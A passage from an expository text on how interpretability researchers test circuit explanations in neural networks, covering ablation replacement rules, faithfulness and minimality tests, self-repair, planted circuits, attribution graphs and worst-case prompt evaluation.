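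Mean and resampled ablation also require choosing reference prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same template. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, averaged over everything the model had been trained on. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do a given task. Their circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

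One of their tasks shows how a narrower reference set can miss part of a circuit. The model reads code that creates a variable as either a set or a string, and later has to continue the variable's name with ".add" or "+=". The two prompts in a pair use the same variable name but different types. Patching in activations from the other prompt therefore preserves the name everywhere, so a circuit can pass without the part that copies the name to the end of the prompt. Replacing activations with their average over all the training data removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues got good scores much more easily with patching, but the resulting circuits were "qualitatively unsatisfying".

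### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their indirect-object circuit in three ways, all with mean ablation. They first tested faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit. The average logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit alone produced 87% of the original difference.

A circuit can pass this test without the backup heads, which do little until someone damages the Name Mover Heads. The second test, completeness, is meant to catch such omissions. The researcher picks a set K of heads from the circuit and removes it from both the circuit C and the full model M. For every possible K, the remaining logit differences should be close:

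|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| ≈ 0

A circuit that lacks the backups fails when K contains the Name Mover Heads, because the full model recovers and the circuit does not.

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. The circuit was close to complete on random subsets and on whole classes of heads. But a greedy search for the worst cases found subsets on which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common. The circuit therefore predicts the effects of some interventions on its own heads very badly, and an average over random subsets would hide these failures.

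The third test, minimality, checks whether the circuit needs every head in it. Removing a backup head on its own changes almost nothing, so for each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set K of other heads such that removing the head matters once K has been removed.

These tests cannot be run exhaustively on 26 heads, but *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) makes circuits small enough to test this way by changing the network. The method repeatedly removes the least important connections and trains an adapter, a small add-on to the weights, so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output. Across four tasks and eight models, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those the best existing method found in the unchanged models.

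Nineteen of these circuits had 13 connections or fewer, and Senthil Kumar tested every subset of each, 5,952 in all. Eleven of the nineteen had no smaller subset that still did the task to the required accuracy. In the worst case, the procedure had kept 12 connections where 3 were enough. These results show exactly which of the nineteen circuits are minimal, but only for adapted models and one replacement rule.

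The indirect-object circuit in the condensed version of GPT-2 small has 24 heads, 17 of which are also among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Senthil Kumar also ran an interchange test on the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads, using Wang and colleagues' account as the causal model. The answer changed as predicted in 93.0% of pairs in the condensed circuit and 73.5% in a circuit from the unchanged model, but in only 64.5% in the full unchanged model. The account therefore fits both circuits better than it fits the full model, probably because the swap acts only on certain listed connections and the original signal can still arrive by other routes in the full model.

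### Testing what the parts compute

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the rest is dispensable. It does not test what the researcher says the parts inside are doing. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) designed a method for both in *Causal Scrubbing*. It works roughly as follows:

1. The researcher states which parts of the network matter and what feature of the input each one computes.
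2. For each part that matters, they pick another input with the same value of that feature.
3. They replace the part's activation with its activation on that other input, and do the same for the parts that feed into it.
4. For every part that supposedly doesn't matter, they insert its activation on an input chosen at random.
5. They measure how much of the network's performance survives.

If a neuron only signals that a variable holds a string, its activations on any two string variables should be interchangeable. Swapping them is a form of resampled ablation in which the hypothesis determines which samples are allowed, so a vague hypothesis permits more damaging swaps and scores worse.

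Gao and colleagues took their standard of faithfulness from causal scrubbing but did not apply it in full. When they forced each node to take only two values, the circuits kept working on only some tasks, so values that should have meant the same thing were not always interchangeable. In early experiments, replacing the supposedly irrelevant nodes with randomly drawn activations also hurt their circuits much more than replacing them with averages. They settled for averages and argue that this does little harm. An average may put the network into a state it never normally reaches, but they expect this to hurt a circuit's performance much more often than it helps, so the score should usually understate how well the circuit works. They also found that performance collapsed when they deleted each circuit from the full model.

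A circuit sometimes outperforms the full model. When other researchers ran the indirect-object circuit on prompts that repeated both names, the ablations made it do better than the full model. Senthil Kumar's circuits for subject-verb agreement had a median accuracy of 0.777, compared with 0.764 for the original models, possibly because ablation removed pathways that distract the model. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence in their circuits will require some variant of causal scrubbing. They also rescale and shift each pruned circuit's final logits to improve its score, and are unsure whether this is justified.

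### From one replacement value to another

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders re-examined published circuits in 2024, including the one for identifying indirect objects. They varied easily overlooked details of the method, such as whether researchers ablate whole components or single connections between them, and whether they replace activations with an average or with values from another prompt. The faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to these changes, so a score such as 87% depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit.

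For the condensed circuits, Senthil Kumar consistently used interchange ablation, which replaces each removed connection's activation with its value on a paired prompt that has a different correct answer. One of the four tasks is to complete a Python docstring, the description at the top of a function, by picking the right argument name out of four. Under interchange ablation, the final circuits for the three models in the table score between 0.97 and 1.00. Senthil Kumar then tested docstring circuits of fixed sizes with mean ablation.

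| Model | Connections kept | Share of all connections | Accuracy under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

Guessing would score 0.25, so the first two circuits reliably rank a wrong name above the correct one. Circuits from the unchanged models were similarly sensitive to the replacement rule when they left out a comparable share of connections, so the adapter does not seem to be the full explanation, although it was trained with interchange ablation and could have come to rely on it. The circuits from the unchanged models that withstood other replacement rules generally kept most of the network. The circuit that survives in the table also kept the largest share, though three cases are too few to establish a pattern. When a circuit is very small, the evaluator replaces nearly everything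 else, so the replacement rule has more influence on the result.

The rule matters for single components too. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied a model of the fruit fly's visual system, whose wiring follows a map of the real fly's neurons. The model has 604 types of connection, few enough to ablate every one, so Dhawan could compare estimated effects with true ones. In larger networks, running every ablation takes too long, so researchers usually estimate the effects. The simplest estimate multiplies the change an ablation makes to a connection's signal by the slope of the output with respect to that signal.

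This estimate depends on the replacement value. Suppose connection A carries a signal of 8 and averages 7, connection B carries 3 and averages 0, and the slope is 1 for both. Setting each to zero changes the output by 8 for A and 3 for B. Setting each to its average changes the output by 1 for A and 3 for B, so the order reverses. In the fly model, Dhawan compared the estimates with the true effects of replacing each connection's signal with an average taken from other movies. Estimates made for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the true effects, compared with 0.126 for estimates made for zero ablation.

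The mismatched estimates still identified most of the important connections. They ranked an important connection (one of the 20 with the largest true effects) above an unimportant one 93.3% of the time, compared with 97.0% for matched estimates. The wrong rule could therefore be good enough for making a shortlist, but it gets the sizes of the effects wrong. The shortlist also depends on the replacement method. When Dhawan measured the true top 20 under zero, mean and counterfactual replacement (which inserts the signal from a different stimulus), only five to seven connections on average were in all three lists.

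A poorly chosen average can even make a meaningless circuit look sufficient. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the model's response on at least six of eight clips. When the search set every other connection to zero, no set of up to 60 connections succeeded. When it replaced them with their averages over the same clip, it found a sufficient set in 16 of 20 cases, with a median size of 4.5 connections. Only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output. The other 13 could not carry information from the clip to the output, so the averages were supplying the information about its motion. This is why the comparison of estimates above took its averages from other movies.

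The most direct test of transfer is to test one set of components under many replacement rules. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used eight rules. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 copies of the letters B and C in varying proportions, and measured how the balance shifted the model's preference between two answer words. They then searched for small sets of attention heads that carry this effect, using two scores. The first is the share of the effect that disappears when the heads are ablated, with a target of 0.85. The second is how closely the effect reappears when the heads' average outputs come from prompts with the opposite balance, with a target of 0.70.

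| Order of the letters | Lowest removal score over eight rules | Lowest recovery score over eight rules |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| All Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Shuffled | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Every set keeps more than half of its effect under the least favourable rule, unlike the docstring circuits that fell to zero, but no set meets both targets under all eight rules. The results may differ from the docstring results because Li and colleagues change at most a dozen heads and leave the rest of the model running, whereas a test of a small circuit replaces almost everything outside it. Leaving the rest running makes the result more stable, but it shows only that the heads influence the answer, not that they could produce it alone.

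### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had produced GPT-2's backup heads. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout. After they ablated one attention layer, a later layer made up for part of the lost effect. They named this the Hydra effect in their paper of that title, and the general term is self-repair.

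*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports self-repair in models of several families and sizes, on ordinary text as well as on special tasks. The repair was imperfect and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Part of it happens without a backup component. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the stream of activations by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head can make the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this can restore up to 30% of the head's direct effect. They also found small sets of neurons that counteract the loss.

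Self-repair defeats the obvious way of forecasting what a combined ablation will do, which is to add up the effects of the single ones. Let dᵢ be the drop in performance after removing component i, and dᵢⱼ the drop after removing both i and j. The forecast is

dᵢⱼ ≈ dᵢ + dⱼ

In the toy network with two redundant hidden units, removing either unit alone causes no drop in the output, and the forecast drop for removing both is also zero. Yet removing both does change the output. More single ablations cannot correct the forecast, because each one already correctly measures the effect of removing one unit alone.

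Self-repair also affects which components a search finds. Senthil Kumar's condensed GPT-2 circuit keeps all three main Name Mover Heads but drops three of the eight backups, probably because the search ranks connections by their effect in an undamaged model, where the backups do little. The circuit still performs the task, but predictions based on it could be wrong about what happens when the Name Mover Heads are knocked out in the original GPT-2.

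The forecast can also overstate the damage. Senthil Kumar removed every possible pair of connections in 48 condensed circuits, and every circuit contained at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the single effects. In 87% of the strong interactions, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. One removal had already eliminated most of the margin between the right and wrong answers, so the second could reduce it only slightly. Adding single effects therefore overstates the damage when components work in sequence and understates it when they are backups for each other.

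Sums can still rank sets of heads well on average, though they can be wrong about whether a particular head helps. Li and colleagues added up each head's direct contribution to the two answer words and compared the sums with the results of ablating 500 sets of heads for each letter order, finding correlations from 0.84 to 0.92. But when they built up sets one head at a time, 17% to 31% of the additions they checked lowered the combined score for removal and recovery.

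### Networks with a planted circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so nobody can check whether the most faithful circuit is the right one. One solution is to build a network around a known circuit. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Every step of the program has a known place in the network, but the weights look unlike those that training produces. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic examples for *InterpBench*. They trained networks with interchange interventions so that chosen components would implement the parts of a given causal model, and penalised any effect that components outside the planned circuit had on the output.

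Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used planted circuits to check their tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They examined six circuits from the literature, two compiled with Tracr and four found in trained transformers, including the indirect-object circuit. They tested whether each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour disappears without the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. The compiled circuits met these criteria, while the discovered ones met them to varying degrees. The tests therefore satisfy the minimum requirement that a known correct circuit should score well.

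A high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is the true one. Adding idle components to a planted circuit leaves its faithfulness unchanged, so the score should be paired with a test of minimality. The replacement rule can also change which components belong in the circuit. If k were 5 on every input in the network with units v and k, the circuit would have to include k under zero ablation but not under mean or resampled ablation. A compiled network has the same ambiguity wherever a component writes a constant, so even a complete listing of the program does not determine the right circuit until someone chooses a replacement rule.

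Planted networks are also easier to analyze than real ones. Gupta and colleagues' training suppresses the influence of everything outside the circuit, which removes the backup routes that make GPT-2 difficult. A method that recovers a planted circuit may therefore still miss GPT-2's Backup Name Mover Heads. The training also controls how the network behaves after swaps, but not necessarily how it behaves when someone sets an activation to zero.

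The circuit track of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark uses both kinds of network. On ordinary language models, it scores a method by the faithfulness of its circuits at different sizes. It also includes an InterpBench model, where the evaluator can check directly whether the method ranks the planted connections above the others. Senthil Kumar reports that EAP-IG generally does best on the track. This method estimates each connection's effect from slopes at several points between two activations rather than at a single point. The faithfulness scores come from patching in activations from a paired prompt, so a method's ranking shows how well its circuits work under that patching rule and, as the docstring results show, may not hold under a different one.

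### Comparing a circuit with chance

An ablation score needs a control because a network with spare capacity can lose many components without much harm. The simplest control is to remove a random set of the same size. Removing all of Senthil Kumar's indirect-object circuits lowered the median accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, where guessing scores 0.50, while removing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. A stricter control replaced each head that feeds the output with another head from the same layer. Accuracy fell to chance or below in 30 of 32 circuits, so the particular heads mattered and not just their layer.

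Li and colleagues similarly compared their sets with random ones that had the same number of heads in each layer. In their main experiment, the selected sets removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the effect of changing the letter counts, and the random sets between 2% and 7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the selected heads were the best of many candidates in a search. Asiaee accounts for this kind of luck by widening the interval around the best candidate's score.

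Li and colleagues instead tested whether the same search could do as well by chance. They scrambled the labels within pairs of prompts and reran the whole selection procedure 99 times. The actual result had an adjusted p-value of 0.01, the smallest value that 99 trials can give. They could do this only for the shuffled letter order, because the other three orders produce the same prompt every time, leaving too few distinct pairs to scramble. The test makes it unlikely that the search found its heads by luck in that setting. It does not rule out that another set of heads would do as well, or show that the selected set would pass under a replacement rule that the search did not use.

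## Predicting the effects of interventions before running them

A researcher can predict the effect of a double ablation by adding up the effects of the single ablations, but has to run those first. If an explanation describes how a network's parts feed into each other, a researcher should be able to predict the size of an ablation's effect from the description alone, then run the ablation to check. Attribution graphs allow such predictions because each graph shows, for one prompt, which internal features drive which others and how strongly.

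### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for two of Anthropic's language models, a small one with 18 layers and Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using parts that are easier to describe, called features. For example, some features respond to the word "digital", and others to the sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. The largest transcoders have 10 to 30 million features, but only about 90 to 235 are active at a typical token. A feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

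Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. The best one for the small model picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected replacement for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original network on the prompt and record its attention weights and the divisors it uses to normalise its activations. The replacement keeps these values whatever else changes.
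2. They replace each MLP with the transcoder features that are active on the prompt.
3. They add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's real output as a constant. In the graph, this constant is an error node, which affects other nodes but has no causes of its own.

The corrected replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. It is also easy to trace, because each feature's input is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Feature s contributes to feature t

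A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the amount that each unit of s adds to t without passing through another feature. If a(s) is 4 and w(s→t) is 0.5, the contribution is 2. Setting s to zero should then lower t's input by 2, as long as the other features stay the same.

Features also act through one another. To count these indirect routes, Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute size of each contribution to t by the total for t, which gives a share M(s→t). The influence of one feature on another is the matching entry of

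M + M² + M³ + …

The first term covers direct connections, the second covers routes with one feature in between, and so on. Suppose an output gets 60% of its input from feature B and 40% from feature A, and B gets 80% of its input from A. B has the stronger direct connection, but A's total influence is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.88, against 0.6 for B, so ablating A should change the output more.

The shares ignore signs, so influence has no direction or units. If A raised the output directly and lowered it by the same amount through B, ablating A would not change the output, even though A's influence would be high.

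### Exact on one prompt

The corrections make the replacement match the original on its prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Suppose part of the original network outputs the larger of two signals, a and b, and a was always larger in the transcoder's training data. A transcoder with one feature that copies a would then have no error on that data. On a prompt with a = 2 and b = 1, the forecasts compare with the original as follows.

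| Intervention | Forecast from the replacement | Original network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Raise a to 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Set a to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Raise b to 3 | 2 | 3 |

Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to a Taylor approximation, a formula that matches a curve at one point and departs from it further away. They also give a case where the transcoder's design could mislead. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders whose features write to a single layer show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges these repeated steps, which makes the graph easier to read but hides the reinforcement. If the original network relies on that reinforcement, the simpler graph is wrong about how the network works.

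### Checking the forecasts in the original network

Researchers can test a graph by perturbing features in the original network and checking whether the effects match it. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. When they reversed the features for 9, it answered 91. Both times the last digit changed and the tens digit stayed the same, as the graph implies. Predicting the exact last digit was less reliable. If reversing the features for 6 makes the model add 9 and 9, the last digit should be 8, as it was. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should make it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, not 91.

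They also tested many forecasts together. A feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of ablating it significantly better than its direct connections alone or its activation strength did. When they ablated the earlier feature in a pair, its influence on the later feature had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on that feature.

A more general test is to make the same perturbation in the replacement model and the original model, then compare the resulting changes. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of the squared change unexplained even with the best possible scaling, so most of the error at that layer seems to be in the direction of the change. Errors compound from layer to layer. The direction gets gradually worse, and the size can become badly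 wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size.

Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention weights at their original values while they perturb the features. This removes one source of error from the experiments, because both the prediction and the measurement omit any effect that works by changing where the model attends. In their case studies, they usually perturb whole groups of features, try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. They call this validation very coarse and note that the graphs yield much finer predictions than it can test.

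### 870 pairs per graph

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to FLUX.1 schnell, which turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise in four steps. In its early layers, the text and the image have separate streams that exchange information only through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained one transcoder per stream for each of the first 16 layers. Each of their graphs explains only the input to one feature at one position and one step.

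They tested 86 graphs in the same way:

1. They took the 30 features in the graph with the most influence on other features.
2. They ablated one of the 30 in the original network, by subtracting what it writes at its own position.
3. They measured the change in the input to each of the other 29.
4. They repeated this for all 30 features, which gives 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs, and compared the measured changes with the influence computed from the graph.

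They discarded pairs in which both numbers were nearly zero. Otherwise the score would have included many trivial successes, since a feature cannot affect features in earlier layers.

| Feature that the graph explains | Graphs | Mean rank correlation | Lowest and highest | Mean linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the image stream | 51 | 0.676 | 0.346 to 0.895 | 0.769 |
| In the text stream | 35 | 0.545 | 0.323 to 0.730 | 0.744 |

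The linear correlations are higher because they depend mostly on the few pairs with the largest effects, which the graphs predict well. Among the rest, pairs with similar influence could differ tenfold or more in their measured effects. The graphs were somewhat less accurate on two other image generators, with median rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.57, compared with 0.69 for image-stream features in the first model.

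Mazur and colleagues let the original network recompute its attention after each ablation, so their test includes effects that the graphs ignore. The test is more lenient in two other respects. The 86 graphs come from the team's case studies, not a random sample, and the team tested each graph before pruning it. A graph for an image feature typically has about 10,000 nodes before pruning and about 310 after, so the correlations apply to a much larger explanation than the one a person would read. Influence can also show only that one effect should be larger than another, not that an ablation will lower a feature's input by 2.

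### What the graphs leave out

Some what-if questions cannot be answered from the graphs, in many cases because the attention weights are frozen. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but does not show that the model attended to it because it followed the word "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features on the correct option but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

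Error nodes are a second gap. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace why the model refused. Mazur and colleagues measured how much of a target feature's input each kind of node supplies in the pruned graphs. Other features supply 84% of the input to text-stream features but only 46% of the input to image-stream features. For image-stream features, error nodes supply 30%, the model's input embeddings supply 12%, and the rest is lost to thresholds and pruning.

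Graphs also show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. By default, the graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits the suppressed features, so readers can't tell from it that ablating the familiar-name features could activate them. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

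### Labels and connections

A forecast of an ablation's effect based only on what a feature seems to represent, without tracing any connections, may be wrong, because a description that predicts when a feature is active does not establish that the network uses the feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from presence in the activations to an explanation of the computation, and claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

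Even features that the network does use can share a label and differ in their effects. Mazur and colleagues found two image-stream features, one at layer 11 and one at layer 12, that respond to reflections in water and mirrors. The earlier feature was by far the largest source in the later one's graph, so they guessed that the later feature would be more entangled with its surroundings. They suppressed each feature on 17 prompts with five random starting points. When the reflection faded or disappeared, the reflecting surface stayed intact in 38 of 44 images for the earlier feature and 18 of 48 for the later one. Someone using only the label "reflections" would have predicted the same result for both. Suppressing two other layer-11 features with only about 1% of the main source's contribution left all 85 images unchanged, which also fits the graph.

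Mazur and colleagues also tested directly whether choosing features by their connections works better than simpler methods. FLUX.1 schnell tends to draw a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a white one. They suppressed the image feature for red along with three features from the text stream, and varied only the rule for choosing those three. An annotator who did not know which rule had been used judged 240 images for each condition.

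| Rule for choosing the companions | Requested colour (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only, no companions | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| Most distinctive compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| Taken from the attribution graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

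The graph's advantage over joint activity in producing the right colour is not statistically significant, but interventions chosen from the graph did less damage to the object. On a related model, FLUX.1 dev, the graph's lead in colour was much larger (81.9% against 62.7%, as judged by a vision-language model on images that started out red). The graph did not predict its worst failure, which came on a prompt for a blue strawberry, where the intervention destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images.

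### Agreement within a tolerance

A correlation does not settle how wrong a single forecast may be. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness so that it does. An explanation is faithful only relative to a model, an intervention family and a tolerance ξ. For every intervention in the family, the forecast has to satisfy

|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ

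where Δℓ is the measured change in the logit of an output token, and Δℓ̂ is the change worked out from the explanation without running the perturbed network. They add a requirement of validity, which is that training must have prepared the model for the perturbed states. Replacing a word with a blank marker is a valid intervention if the model saw such markers in training, and inserting an arbitrary value usually isn't.

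This standard is stricter than an average score. In the toy network with two redundant hidden units, the account that those units do nothing was right on 31 of 32 questions, but with a small tolerance it is unfaithful over that family of interventions because it is wrong about one double ablation. However, the definition doesn't reward using a wide family, and the validity requirement rules out many of the interventions that have exposed weak circuits, such as setting components to zero.

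Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, that allows exact predictions for one family of interventions, removing concepts. Its last internal step passes through a layer of named concepts. The path from this layer to the logits is linear, so each logit is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. If "sports" contributes 1.2 to a logit, "news" 0.5 and the remainder 0.3, the logit is 2.0, and removing "sports" must leave 0.8. This does not explain how the earlier layers identified the text as being about sports.

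Their explanations in terms of input words fit the definition less well. They measure a word's importance by masking it and running the network again, so the score for a single word is a measurement rather than a forecast. The scores give a forecast only when someone adds them to predict the effect of masking several words at once. Interactions between words could then make the sum inaccurate, as interactions between attention heads do.

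An explanation can also predict an intervention's effect exactly but describe the intervention misleadingly. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. The explanation correctly predicts how changing the variable affects the output, but the label omits gender, which the intervention also changes. Madsen and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of the human description as a separate requirement, which numerical tests cannot check.

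### Forecasts without a description

Tomaszewski's predictor of ablation effects does not use a description. In what he calls self-interventional learning, a system ablates parts of its own network, records the effects and trains the predictor on them. He did not tell the system which components he had designed to be critical, redundant or complementary. He tested the predictor on a fixed set of ablation pairs that the system had never performed, and its rank correlation on them reached 0.883 as the system learned from more pairs. Choosing the training pairs by a rule meant to find informative pairs worked no better than choosing them at random.

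As a control, he trained the same kind of predictor on the same pairwise results after shuffling which result belonged to which intervention. Its average error was 0.0740, against 0.0138 for the one trained on unshuffled results. The original predictor's accuracy therefore comes from learning the effects of particular interventions, since a predictor that learned only the typical size of an effect would have done equally well when trained on shuffled data.

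The predictor also helped choose changes to the network's structure. It reduced normalised regret, which measures how far a choice falls short of the best one available, from 0.383 with random choices to 0.261. But it did not significantly outperform a simpler policy that used the recorded effects directly. Its advantage was concentrated in decisions about redundant components, where adding up the effects of single ablations fails.

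Tomaszewski notes that a predictor of this kind can be useful even if it means nothing to a person. A score that counts correct forecasts does not distinguish such a predictor from an attribution graph. His rank correlation is higher than those for the graphs, but the networks are too different for a fair comparison.

A table of the toy network's 32 measured outputs would match the full account's perfect score. If someone forced h₁ on while all three inputs were false, the full account would correctly predict "true", but the table would have no entry. Someone could add rows for forced units, though, and a trained predictor might get the answer right without them. The account may be better only because it covers more interventions than the table, or it may provide something that correct predictions alone cannot, however many there are.

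## Tests on changed inputs

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and most circuits come from prompts that follow a few templates. Someone who explains how a network names the indirect object presumably means the explanation to hold for other sentences too. Researchers can test this by using the explanation to predict what the network will do on new prompts, then comparing the predictions with what it does.

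### The same heads without the same algorithm

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small eliminates the repeated name and outputs the one that remains. If both names repeat, this procedure gives no answer. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* tests this case with a variant called DoubleIO, which inserts "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the usual sentence. A second variant, TripleIO, also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary appears three times and John twice. A network that suppresses the most repeated name should then answer "John". The researchers ran 200 prompts of each kind through the full model, and through the circuit with everything outside it replaced by its average activation.

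| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice (DoubleIO) | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times (TripleIO) | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model still ranks "Mary" above the other name on about 89% of the DoubleIO prompts, so the three-step algorithm does not describe its behavior on them. The circuit is right almost every time because the ablations keep the extra mentions of "Mary" from affecting it. The researchers traced this distortion to one Duplicate Token Head in the fourth layer. The circuit matches the model less closely with each added "Mary".

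The researchers then restored the ablated paths from the extra mentions of "Mary" into the heads that detect repeats. This added 10 connections for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO to the circuit's 110. The circuit's logit difference fell to 1.62 on DoubleIO and 0.97 on TripleIO, both between 75% and 80% of the model's. They also repeated Wang and colleagues' search on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads and no others.

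The list of heads carried over to the new prompts and the list of connections nearly did, but the algorithm failed. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair for the heads. But a list of heads helps with few what-if questions. It shows where to intervene, but not what the model will do when Mary appears twice. The algorithm did imply a prediction for that case, and the prediction was wrong.

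The measurements suggest a better account. The model's logit difference shrinks with each added mention of Mary, as it would if the heads suppressed every repeated name to some degree. The model also does better when the indirect object comes first, and one early head attends mostly to whichever name appeared first. An account with variables for the number of mentions and the order of the names would be deeper in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, since the original account left both in the background. The researchers leave the details of how the model chooses between two repeated names to later work.

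### The average prompt and the worst one

A circuit can also fail on prompts from the same templates used to find it. If these failures are rare, an average over many prompts will hide them, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. The first is the indirect-object circuit, the second completes Python docstrings in a small four-layer model, and the third makes GPT-2 small continue "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94.

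They measured the departure with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities M and the circuit's probabilities C:

KL = sum over tokens t of M(t) × ln(M(t) / C(t))

The divergence is zero when the circuit's predictions match the model's exactly. If the model were certain of one word, a divergence of 0.59 would mean the circuit gives that word a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean about 0.015%.

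To run a circuit, they replaced all activations outside it with those from a second prompt. In one experiment, they paired prompts the same way the circuits' discoverers had. For the indirect-object task, this meant that the second prompt mentioned the same place and object as the first. In the other experiment, the second prompt could be any prompt from the task. Each experiment used a million pairs.

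| Circuit | Mean, original pairing | 99th percentile, original pairing | Worst, original pairing | Mean, any pairing | Worst, any pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

With the original pairing, the indirect-object circuit's worst case is about 15 times its mean. The paper lists ten of the worst prompts, and none looks unusual. In one, Alicia and Steven have fun at the hospital and Steven gives a kiss to someone. The full model predicts "Alicia" and the circuit predicts "Steven". In all ten, the model predicts the right name and the circuit predicts the repeated one, which it is supposed to rule out.

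In eight of the ten, the object given is a kiss, a necklace or a ring. The dataset has only eight objects, three of them romantic, so a few such cases would turn up by chance. But when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the prompts by object, the circuit again did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace". They suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only when a romantic object appears, whereas Wang and colleagues' explanation gives the object no role.

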